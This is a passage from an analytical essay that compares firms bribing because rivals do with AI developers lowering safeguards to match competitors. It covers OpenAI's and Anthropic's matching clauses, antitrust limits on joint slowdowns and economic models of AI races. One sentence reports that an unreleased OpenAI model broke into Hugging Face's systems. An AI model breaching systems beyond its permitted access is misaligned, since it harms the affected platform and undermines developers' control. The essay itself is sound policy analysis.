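A harder problem is that the data contain only detected cases. Excluding cases that began in a firm's home country avoids one bias but may create another. When a government starts to investigate its own exporters, it will sometimes uncover a bribe before a foreign prosecutor does. That case then drops out of the count, and the country's firms appear to bribe less even if their behavior hasn't changed. The reviewed countries brought far more cases after 2010, so this could explain some of the measured fall.

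Detection also differs between competitors. An appendix table lists 101 cases for British companies from 2010 to 2019 and only 12 for Chinese ones. (The table's totals are higher than those in the main text, so the exact numbers are uncertain.) Chinese firms may have bribed less, or had less contact with the American authorities, who uncover a large share of the cases. The data are therefore thinnest for the competitors that Western companies complain about most.

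The competition measure covers trade in goods, so it can miss rivalry between construction companies, which often work for governments. Counts of corporate cases also leave out bribes that officials collect from other people. Crippa and colleagues cite a study by Bologna Pavlik and Desierto, who found that officials turned to illegal businesses for bribes after the FCPA came into force.

The evidence from Vietnam and the worldwide data agree, and the theory behind them is plausible. Some leakage probably occurs where firms inside and outside the Convention compete for the same business. But nobody has a reliable estimate of its size, and the claim that it outweighs the reduction in bribery is doubtful.

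### What leakage means for a firm that refuses

Leakage, where a rival pays the bribe instead, weakens the common argument that refusing to bribe helps clean up the host country. A manager who turns down a corrupt minister can't assume the minister will go unpaid if the market is full of unregulated competitors, but can be more confident of it if there are few.

It doesn't follow that the firm may pay. If a bribe wrongs the public because it pays an official to neglect his duty, the wrong is the same whether or not another firm would have paid. Even under Green's test, leakage would help a firm show only that its refusal would not lead others to refrain, not that others would do something worse. A rival may pay the same bribe and do the job equally well. The new briber might be a less capable firm. Chapman and colleagues' model gives some reason to expect this, since unproductive firms have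 the least hope of winning honestly. But a company can't infer from an average across many markets who would win a particular contract or how well that firm would carry it out.

For governments, leakage is mainly a reason to extend the ban to more rivals. Crippa and colleagues draw this conclusion and contrast it with Trump's pause in FCPA enforcement. In the example, if the ban also covered C and D, the official would receive no bribes. Repealing the ban on A and B would bring them back and drive D out, so three firms would again be paying bribes instead of two.

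The case for repeal would be stronger if leakage exceeded compliance. Lifting the rule would then reduce the total number of bribes in the most competitive markets, because the returning firms would displace a larger number of outsiders. This argument depends on the least certain of the estimates, and Trump's order did not make it.

### The replacement excuse in the laboratory

A manager who believes that someone else will pay the bribe may find it easier to pay, even if he is wrong. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested how strongly people respond to this kind of thought, which they call "replacement logic". In their corruption example, someone who wants an illegitimate permit needs only one official who will take a bribe, so an official who thinks his colleagues are corrupt may decide that he might as well take the money.

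In their main experiment, 252 people, mostly students, chose between receiving €10 and saving a healthy young mouse. Those who took the money agreed to have the mouse gassed, and a video showed them how this would happen. The mice were left over from laboratory breeding, and the laboratory would have killed them all without the experiment, but the participants learned this only afterwards. When people decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money.

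Other participants decided in groups of eight, at the same time and without consulting each other. If anyone in the group took the money, all eight mice died. Each person who took it received €10 regardless of what the others did. In this version, 58.6 percent took the money, and the mice in every group died.

People were more likely to take the money if they thought someone else in the group would take it anyway. This belief was correct, since at least one person in every group took the money. It was also partly self-fulfilling, because some of those people took the money because they believed the same thing.

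The effect was similar when people chose between taking €10 for themselves and having €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7 percent took the money. In groups, where one selfish choice destroyed all eight donations, 58.3 percent did. The groups' share rose by another 12.5 percentage points when they played again after learning that somebody had destroyed the donations. Among people who decided alone, the share hardly changed the second time.

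The experiment separates the replacement argument from the complaint about unfair competition. A participant who refused lost €10, but nobody else received it, whereas a firm that refuses to bribe may lose the contract to a rival. Believing that refusing would achieve nothing was enough to make people more willing to do harm. The temptation might be stronger if a competitor gained from the refusal, though a choice involving €10 and a mouse is very different from one involving an aircraft contract.

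The results show how people respond to the excuse, not whether it is a good one. In both experiments, about 18 percent of people who were certain their choice would make no difference still refused the money. Falk and colleagues also quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, who went to prison for his part in the company's fraud. He said that if he had refused, the company would have found someone else to do his job, "but that doesn't excuse it".

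In another version of the charity experiment, the eight people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95 percent of those who followed kept the money. Bidders for a contract seldom know this much about each other, so they are more like the participants who chose without seeing what the others did.

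## What AI developers say they will do if rivals lower their safeguards

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that say what they may do if a competitor takes fewer precautions. These frameworks are policies on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. A developer might promise, for example, that any system able to help someone make a biological weapon will have filters that block such requests. Most frameworks are voluntary, and a developer can rewrite its own. AI developers can see more of what their rivals do than bidders for a public contract, who seldom know whether a rival has paid a bribe, because developers sell their systems openly and publish some test results.

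In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025. At least six of them indicated that they compare their systems with competitors' when they assess "marginal risk", the risk a system adds to what already exists. The comparison matters most when it leads to a matching clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. OpenAI and Anthropic have written the most explicit matching clauses.

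### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, had no clause about rivals lowering their safeguards. The company added one in the second version, in April 2025. This version has two levels of dangerous capability. A system with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A system with Critical capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well.

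Under the clause, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one area, such as cybersecurity, if it can "rigorously confirm" that another leading developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It attaches three further conditions:

- OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
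- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the new version, says "we may adjust our requirements" if rivals lower their safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that statement the next day. The post goes on to list conditions that make the policy narrower than the statement alone suggests.

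The third condition prevents only some kinds of race to the bottom. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10. Two developers with OpenAI's clause are at 8, and a third, without the clause, releases a comparable system at 3. The first two may now drop to 4, and if the third drops to 1, they may follow it to 2. Neither can start the decline or fall below the least careful developer, but both can lower their safeguards again each time that developer does. The condition about overall risk might stop the decline earlier, if OpenAI applied it strictly.

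Competitors' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when the company does not invoke the clause. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advises OpenAI's leadership on whether a system's safeguards are sufficient. The committee must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how well other developers protect their systems. At this stage, the framework does not require OpenAI to announce anything or to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient without the company saying that it had lowered a requirement.

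The April 2025 clause is the latest known wording, but OpenAI may soon replace it. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, was approaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which gave Astra that rating on 1 September, still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version, and the company does not appear to have published a new one that autumn.

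In those months, OpenAI did the opposite of what the clause describes. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that new safeguards were guiding the pace of its work. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases. This is the company's own account, but it does show OpenAI accepting delays for reasons other than a promise that competitors would do the same.

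### How Anthropic reversed its default

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started with a much narrower exception. Williams and colleagues report that its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help defend against it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments.

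A broader provision replaced this one in October 2024. It is a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

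In the main text of the same policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model needed stricter security than the company had in place. The pause would cover any model at least as capable and last until the company's security met the required standard. Anthropic could also withdraw a model from use or, as a last resort, delete it. The section containing these promises made no exception for what competitors did.

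Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the latest version found, version 3.4 from July 2026, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

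The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says that it cannot commit to the second list alone. In an appendix it makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
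- **All relevant competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that each of them can make such an argument, Anthropic will reduce risk at least as much as they do, and delay its work if necessary.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt something equivalent at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

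The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is the probable cause.

None of the three promises covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation the level-playing-field argument is about. Suppose Anthropic has two rivals at its own level, one careful and one careless. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because it requires all the competitors to be careful. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from any promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances too.

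The new policy is stricter about procedure. If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and continues partly because others would pose the risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

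Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. An online commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and said the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional.

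The footnote on competitors shows that the old pledge always had an exception. But the critics are right that the change is large, because Anthropic reversed the default. Previously, it had to identify a dangerous competitor to use the exception. Now its promise to delay applies only if it has a clear lead or evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. Anthropic can therefore continue when it knows little about its competitors, whereas the old policy required it to stop.

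### Weaker wording at other companies

In the second version of its framework, released in February 2025, Google DeepMind added that adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", as quoted by Williams and colleagues. The company removed that line in September 2025, but version 3.0 still describes some safeguards as much less valuable to society if only some developers use them. Version 3.0 also allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

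Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, has no separate clause about competitors, but their models can affect whether Meta's own count as dangerous. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, a second model with the same dangerous ability is never critical, since someone could use the first. Meta would then have no requirement to lower for the second model and no change to announce. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

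Microsoft and Amazon are vaguer. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model helps more than published research or existing tools such as internet search. Those tools may or may not include competitors' models.

The table compares the provisions that deal most directly with competitors.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
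|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A rival builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | No promise to delay unless Anthropic clearly leads or all relevant rivals are careful | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| **Who checks** | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic; board and trust approve if the comparison plays a major role | No outside check in the passage |
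| **Disclosure** | The change, and evidence of staying ahead of the rival | The overall risk from AI | Comparison with rivals, its role in the decision, benefits and advocacy | None in the passage |
| **Floor** | Above the rival's level | None stated | Present protections against chemical and biological weapons | None stated |

In every column, the developer that would benefit from lowering its safeguards also decides whether the facts justify doing so. Anthropic's current policy requires outsiders to review a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if Anthropic's trust asks for a review. A separate outside review checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but it does not focus on the results.

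The checking is difficult even for an honest developer. First it has to establish what the competitor's system can do. Williams and colleagues point out that in May 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and applied the stricter protections anyway. Then the developer has to judge the competitor's safeguards. Some of these are confidential, and a tester who sees only the finished product may miss precautions the competitor took earlier.

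A developer may overestimate a competitor's system, or fail to notice its safeguards, and wrongly conclude that it is justified in lowering its own. Commercial pressure makes both mistakes more likely. In 1975, Lockheed's chairman similarly could offer senators little more than gossip about his competitors' bribes.

OpenAI would also have to show that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, and whether it could do so depends on the type of harm. If a terrorist can already get the same help from an unprotected system, a second one may add little risk. But if a system sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever the competitor's system does.

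### Which answers to bribery these texts resemble

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old footnote allow the company to match rivals' lower safeguards under certain conditions, as Green's test allows a firm to pay a bribe that is demanded of it. Green also requires that joining in not cause significantly more harm, and that the firm judge its conduct as if everyone knew about it. OpenAI goes further on the second point by promising to tell the public. Anthropic's promise to press for regulation resembles Green's duty to work against a bad practice that one has joined. Under the footnote, Anthropic would do this after deciding to lower its safeguards, whereas Heath would excuse a company only if it had lobbied beforehand.

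Neither text includes Green's first condition, that refraining would cause serious and unavoidable harm to oneself. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to show that they would lose anything by keeping their safeguards. Their stated reason, that stricter safeguards at one company achieve little if the danger comes from another, is closer to the replacement argument. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about falling behind, although no framework includes this reason.

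Anthropic's current policy resembles Article 15 of the OECD Convention, which brought the treaty into force only after enough large exporters had ratified it. In both cases a party accepts a burdensome rule once it has some assurance about the others. Any government could look up who had ratified the Convention, but it is much harder to find out whether a competitor can make a strong argument for the safety of an unreleased model. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

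Some of Anthropic's commitments apply whatever other companies do. For example, it says that it will keep or improve its present protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. Its position on that danger resembles that of the philosophers who think a rival's bribe doesn't make it acceptable to pay one.

### Attempts to bind every developer

Developers also called for common rules in 2026. A July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, sought a shared approach to the speed of development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators who work inside each developer, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

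Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then pledged that his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI thus pledged to adopt a competitor's stricter practice, whereas a matching clause allows a developer to lower its safeguards when a competitor does. Evaluators inside both companies could also supply some of the evidence that the companies' policies on rivals require. The second and third steps are harder because no company can take them alone.

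OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the same month (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Its call resembles General Electric's support for an anti-bribery treaty. A company that already pays for safeguards has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for them too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's work, a competitor without such monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing.

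Some laws already apply to several developers at once. OpenAI has a separate governance framework for its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But shared rules can still let developers lower their safeguards to match rivals'. Williams and colleagues find that the European code seems to let a developer compare its security with that of openly available models. They find it less clear whether the code allows this comparison for other safeguards, such as those against misuse.

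On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. An integrity pact for a public contract is stricter, because a bidder that breaks it can lose the contract and a deposit. The accord gives the signatories a common text that outsiders can use to criticise a company that ignores its auditor, but it does not bind foreign developers.

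### The case against slowing down

Trump signed the accord but rejected slowing down. CBS News quoted him that week as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His argument resembles his case for pausing FCPA enforcement. If American companies hold back and foreign ones do not, the United States loses business and perhaps military strength to foreign rivals. A lost lead in AI might be harder to recover than a lost port, since a developer can use its best systems to build the next ones.

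Anthropic makes a similar argument about a developer that pauses alone, but it does not depend on nationality. Anthropic thinks such a pause could make the world less safe, which is a stronger claim than the replacement argument's, that the pause would achieve nothing. The brewery Green discusses similarly called itself the most responsible firm in its market, and Green required it to prove this beyond reasonable doubt.

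The strength of either argument depends on how far ahead the careful developer is and how much time the safeguards take. A developer with a one-year lead can spend three months on testing and still be first, but a two-week lead is too short for that. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead follows this reasoning. A developer also loses much less ground by adding monitoring than by stopping completely, so an argument against pausing is not necessarily an argument against other safeguards.

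Both arguments concern a developer or country that slows down alone. If every developer slowed by the same amount, none would gain ground on the others. An opponent of common rules therefore also has to argue that some developers would refuse to join, or would join and cheat. This worry is reasonable for developers in countries with hostile governments, and China's absence from the OECD Convention shows that a rule can cover most large economies and still leave out the competitor people worry about most.

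### Why competition law gets in the way

Developers who agree to slow down together may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, and judge others by their effects. If two developers agreed to hold back their new models for six months, a prosecutor could call this a restriction of output. Customers could sue for three times their losses.

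Developers who agree to a joint delay may break antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that courts could not accept this defence, because the defence assumed that competition itself was harmful, which was a question for Congress. Developers who defended a joint delay by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would make much the same argument.

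Regulators have reason to be suspicious of technical cooperation between competitors, who can also use it to keep standards low. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology. AI developers who jointly decided how far to lower their safeguards would risk a similar case.

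The law allows other kinds of cooperation. A developer can decide on its own to slow down, and it can announce a policy that others independently choose to copy. Companies can lobby together for a law that binds them all. They can usually share safety research and help write technical standards, as long as they don't use this to hide agreements about prices or release dates. In the United States they can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits.

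Amodei's first step should therefore cause few problems, because each company can admit outside evaluators on its own. An agreement on the pace of progress carries more risk. The checking that the matching clauses require also carries more risk if competitors exchange details of unreleased models directly. An independent evaluator could reduce that risk by examining both models and reporting only whether their safeguards are comparable.

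Companies that sign an integrity pact are in an easier legal position than AI developers who agree to delay a release, because the companies promise not to commit a crime, while the developers would be withholding products they may lawfully sell. A statute that required the delay, or exempted the agreement from antitrust law, would remove most of this difficulty, which gives developers who want a slower pace another reason to ask for mandatory rules.

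## How far the bribery precedent carries over to AI safety

Philosophers and lawyers have argued for half a century about paying bribes because competitors do, and economists have modelled AI races for about a decade. There seems to be little or no published work that compares the two directly, so a comparison has to draw on both literatures. Some differences between paying a bribe and dropping a safeguard make it easier for an AI developer than for a bidder to defend matching what competitors do, and others make it harder.

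### Who suffers, and what forbids the act

A bribe for a contract harms the public the official serves and any bidder who stays honest. A dropped safeguard can harm the developer's own users, who accept some of the risk. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice, for example, knows it may be wrong. But people killed in an attack that a model helped to plan never accepted that risk, and they may live in a country where the developer has no customers. Polling also suggests that many people dislike the pace of AI development. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post whose author had an AI agent look up the figures, reports that in a February 2026 Pew poll, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly.

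Bystanders do not consent to the risks AI developers impose on them, just as taxpayers do not consent to corrupt contracts. Bystanders have a claim against a developer that endangers them, and they keep that claim even if another developer endangers them too.

Bribery and dropping a safeguard differ, though, in what makes them wrong. On Carson's account, a bribe pays an official to break the promise that came with the office, even if the road turns out well. A developer that drops a safeguard doesn't corrupt anyone. If it wrongs people, it does so by exposing them to danger, and how badly it wrongs them depends partly on how much danger it adds. What rivals do therefore matters more for safeguards than for bribes, and this strengthens the case for matching rivals' lower standards when their systems already pose the same danger.

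A developer may also have made its own promise by publishing a safety framework. If it later ignores the framework, customers and employees who relied on it have a complaint. That complaint is weaker if the framework includes a matching clause, because the developer warned them in advance that its promise depended on what rivals do. Bystanders who never read the framework received no such warning.

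Foreign bribery is a crime in nearly all the large exporting countries, whereas most AI safety frameworks are voluntary. A developer today is closer to Lockheed in 1975, before the US banned foreign bribery, than to Siemens in 2005, after Germany had done so. Its situation often meets Kavka's first restriction, that no effective authority punishes the violation. The lack of a law makes it easier to defend matching competitors' lower standards, but it also gives the developer more reason to push for a law.

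### Degrees of safety and hidden models

A company either bribes a minister or doesn't, but safeguards come in degrees, since a filter can be stricter or looser and testing can last a week or three months. Some safeguards mostly block harmless questions, and nobody is wronged if a company drops them. An absolute ban on lowering any safeguard would therefore be unreasonable, unlike an absolute ban on bribing ministers.

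However, a sliding scale makes it easier for a developer to deceive itself, because each cut looks minor. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how cuts can spread. A company that shifts spending from safety to speed improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut their own safety spending. This assumes that safety work adds less speed than other investments do. Safety work may still add some, so a developer that cuts it may gain less speed than expected.

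AI developers can check on rivals more easily than bidders can check whether competitors pay bribes, since anyone with access to a released model can test whether it refuses dangerous requests. But outsiders can't test a model that a rival uses only internally, and a developer shouldn't take risks out of fear of what a rival may be hiding.

The Manhattan Project shows how such a fear can mislead people. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that some of the project's physicists feared an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. He later decided to go ahead if calculations put the danger below about three in a million. Polborn calls that degree of precision pure fantasy. Albert Speer,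 the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that similar worries had contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. Speer is not a fully reliable witness, but if he was right, the Americans accepted the risk partly to beat a rival that had already given up.

AI Impacts, a research group, makes a related distinction between a situation that really is a race and one in which people are merely racing. A developer that justifies exposing other people to harm by saying it has to win needs to show that the incentives have the structure of a race, not just that everybody is racing.

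### A lost contract or a less careful leader

Corrupt contracts waste public money and sometimes kill people, as when a bribed inspector overlooks a cracked dam. The worst outcomes AI researchers worry about are far more severe and include human extinction. Such severe harm makes it harder to justify adding to the risk, but it also makes it more alarming to let a careless developer take the lead, so both critics and defenders of the level-playing-field argument can appeal to it.

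Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the second view. *Against Racing to AGI* quotes and disputes his claim that in a race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who reason this way, and find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival, could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the technology.

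A bidder that loses one contract can compete for the next on much the same terms. An AI developer that falls behind may find it harder to catch up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, give several reasons why the first developer to release a product may keep its advantage:

- Its users' questions and corrections provide data for improving the model.
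- A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster.
- Customers who have fitted a system into their work find it costly to switch.

If these advantages are large, a careful developer that keeps a safeguard its rivals skip may lose the lead to a careless one for years. Of all the differences between bribery and AI safety, this one most strongly supports the argument that a developer may lower its standards to match its rivals.

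### Two releases and their combined risk

When several firms bribe for one contract, usually only one wins it, so the public suffers one corrupt award. But two AI developers can both release their systems, which exposes the public to the risks of both.

Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing a severe incident with a certain safeguard and a 3 percent chance without it. A careful developer's rival has already dropped the safeguard. If the careful developer keeps its own, the chance that at least one of the two systems causes a severe incident is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or 3.97 percent. If it drops the safeguard too, that chance rises to 1 − (0.97 × 0.97), or 5.91 percent.

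With both safeguards, the risk was 1.99 percent. The rival added 1.98 percentage points by dropping its safeguard, and the careful developer would add another 1.94 by dropping its own. A developer in this position can't say the damage is already done, because it would add almost as much risk as its rival did.

However, the result assumes that customers stay where they are and that the two systems fail independently. The first assumption is wrong if users dislike the safeguard and leave, which matters if each system's risk grows with its use. The table shows how the total risk changes when either assumption is wrong.

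| | Careful developer keeps the safeguard | Careful developer drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **No users move, independent risks** | 3.97% | 5.91% |
| **Half its users move to the rival** | 4.94% | 5.91% |
| **All its users move to the rival** | 5.91% | 5.91% |
| **No users move, one shared danger** | 3% | 3% |

When all the users move to the rival, its system does twice as much work without the safeguard. The total work done without the safeguard is then the same as if both developers had dropped it, so the replacement argument is correct in this case.

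Most ordinary customers would never notice that a system won't help them make a weapon, and few are likely to leave over it. But the people who want that help would leave first, so after only a small share of users had moved, the total harm from deliberate misuse could be about the same as if the company had never refused. The risk of accidents, such as bad medical advice, shifts to competitors only as fast as ordinary users do.

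The last row describes a danger that both systems share. In Polborn's model, the technology becomes catastrophic at some unknown level of power, and everybody suffers if any developer crosses that level. The total risk depends only on the least restrained developer. If that developer has a 3 percent chance of crossing the level, the total risk is 3 percent, whatever a more careful developer does.

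The risks from rival AI systems are probably partly shared and partly independent. Choi and colleagues assume that these risks are positively correlated because developers build their models in similar ways and may inherit the same faults. But two companies with similar models can still make separate mistakes in how they store, test or monitor them. A company that keeps its safeguard against those mistakes prevents harm even if its rival has no safeguard.

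### When one developer's restraint changes what others do

The calculation so far assumes that the rival keeps its safeguard off whatever the careful developer does. If the rival would restore its safeguard on seeing the careful developer keep its own on, the total would fall to 1.99 percent. There are several recent models of when a rival would respond this way.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Contrary to what the replacement argument predicts, if one company can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

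A credible commitment is hard to make, though, and without one the same model can produce a very bad race. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects to lose on balance from reaching AGI. Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A company that drops out still suffers if another causes a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A bidder that withdraws from a corrupt road tender doesn't face this problem, because it doesn't have to use the road that the winner builds.

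*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows more exactly how the answer depends on risk. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances steadily but more slowly than the firms can. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can race at full speed or pace itself, which means advancing no faster than safety research does.

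Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's capabilities, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30 percent. Profits therefore grow at 10 percent a year if both firms race and at 5 percent if both slow to the pace of safety, so both prefer slowing down together once the rate of disaster is above 5 percent a year. But a firm that slows down alone gives up 20 points of growth, half of what it gains from racing, so it will do so only if the rate of disaster is above 20 percent a year.

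There are then three possibilities:

- Below 5 percent, both firms race, and one firm's restraint achieves nothing.
- Between 5 and 20 percent, each firm does best to race if its rival always races, but they can also sustain a slower pace if each expects the other to respond to restraint.
- Above 20 percent, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

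As in the middle band of the bidding example, a developer in this range may be telling the truth when it says it races only because others do. But its rivals can say the same, and all of them would prefer to slow down together.

These thresholds are too high from the public's point of view, because the firms in the model care about disaster only insofar as it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the firms would slow down at lower levels of risk if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Competitive self-interest may eventually lead developers to hold back, but only when the risk is higher than any regulator would accept for an aircraft.

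Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide a new model for six months can race for that long before its rival notices, which in the example gives it a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can therefore keep to a slower pace only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay. The evaluators in the first of Amodei's three steps could therefore reassure a company's rivals as well as check its safety.

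Choi and colleagues find a similar pattern in a model where two firms decide whether to release a product now or test it first. At lower levels of risk, the advantage of going first can lead both to release too early. In some cases each would wait if it expected the other to, and only the fear of missing out makes them hurry. Visible restraint by one firm could then change the other's decision. As the risk rises, a firm may prefer to let its rival go first and learn from the results. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, which may be true of a faulty chatbot but not of a model that outsiders have copied.

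Economists disagree about whether more competitors make restraint harder. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms mean more speed and less safety. In Polborn's earlier model, restraint can be hardest with just two firms. A firm's gain from slightly loosening its restraint is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms. This expression equals 0.25 for two firms, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more firms. The number of rivals is therefore not a reliable predictor of how they will respond.

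Polborn also finds that complete recklessness is always one possible outcome, but often not the only one. If the firms choose in turn instead of all at once, they settle on the safest level that the most reckless of them will accept. A developer that moves early and openly may therefore improve the outcome.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of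 the game.

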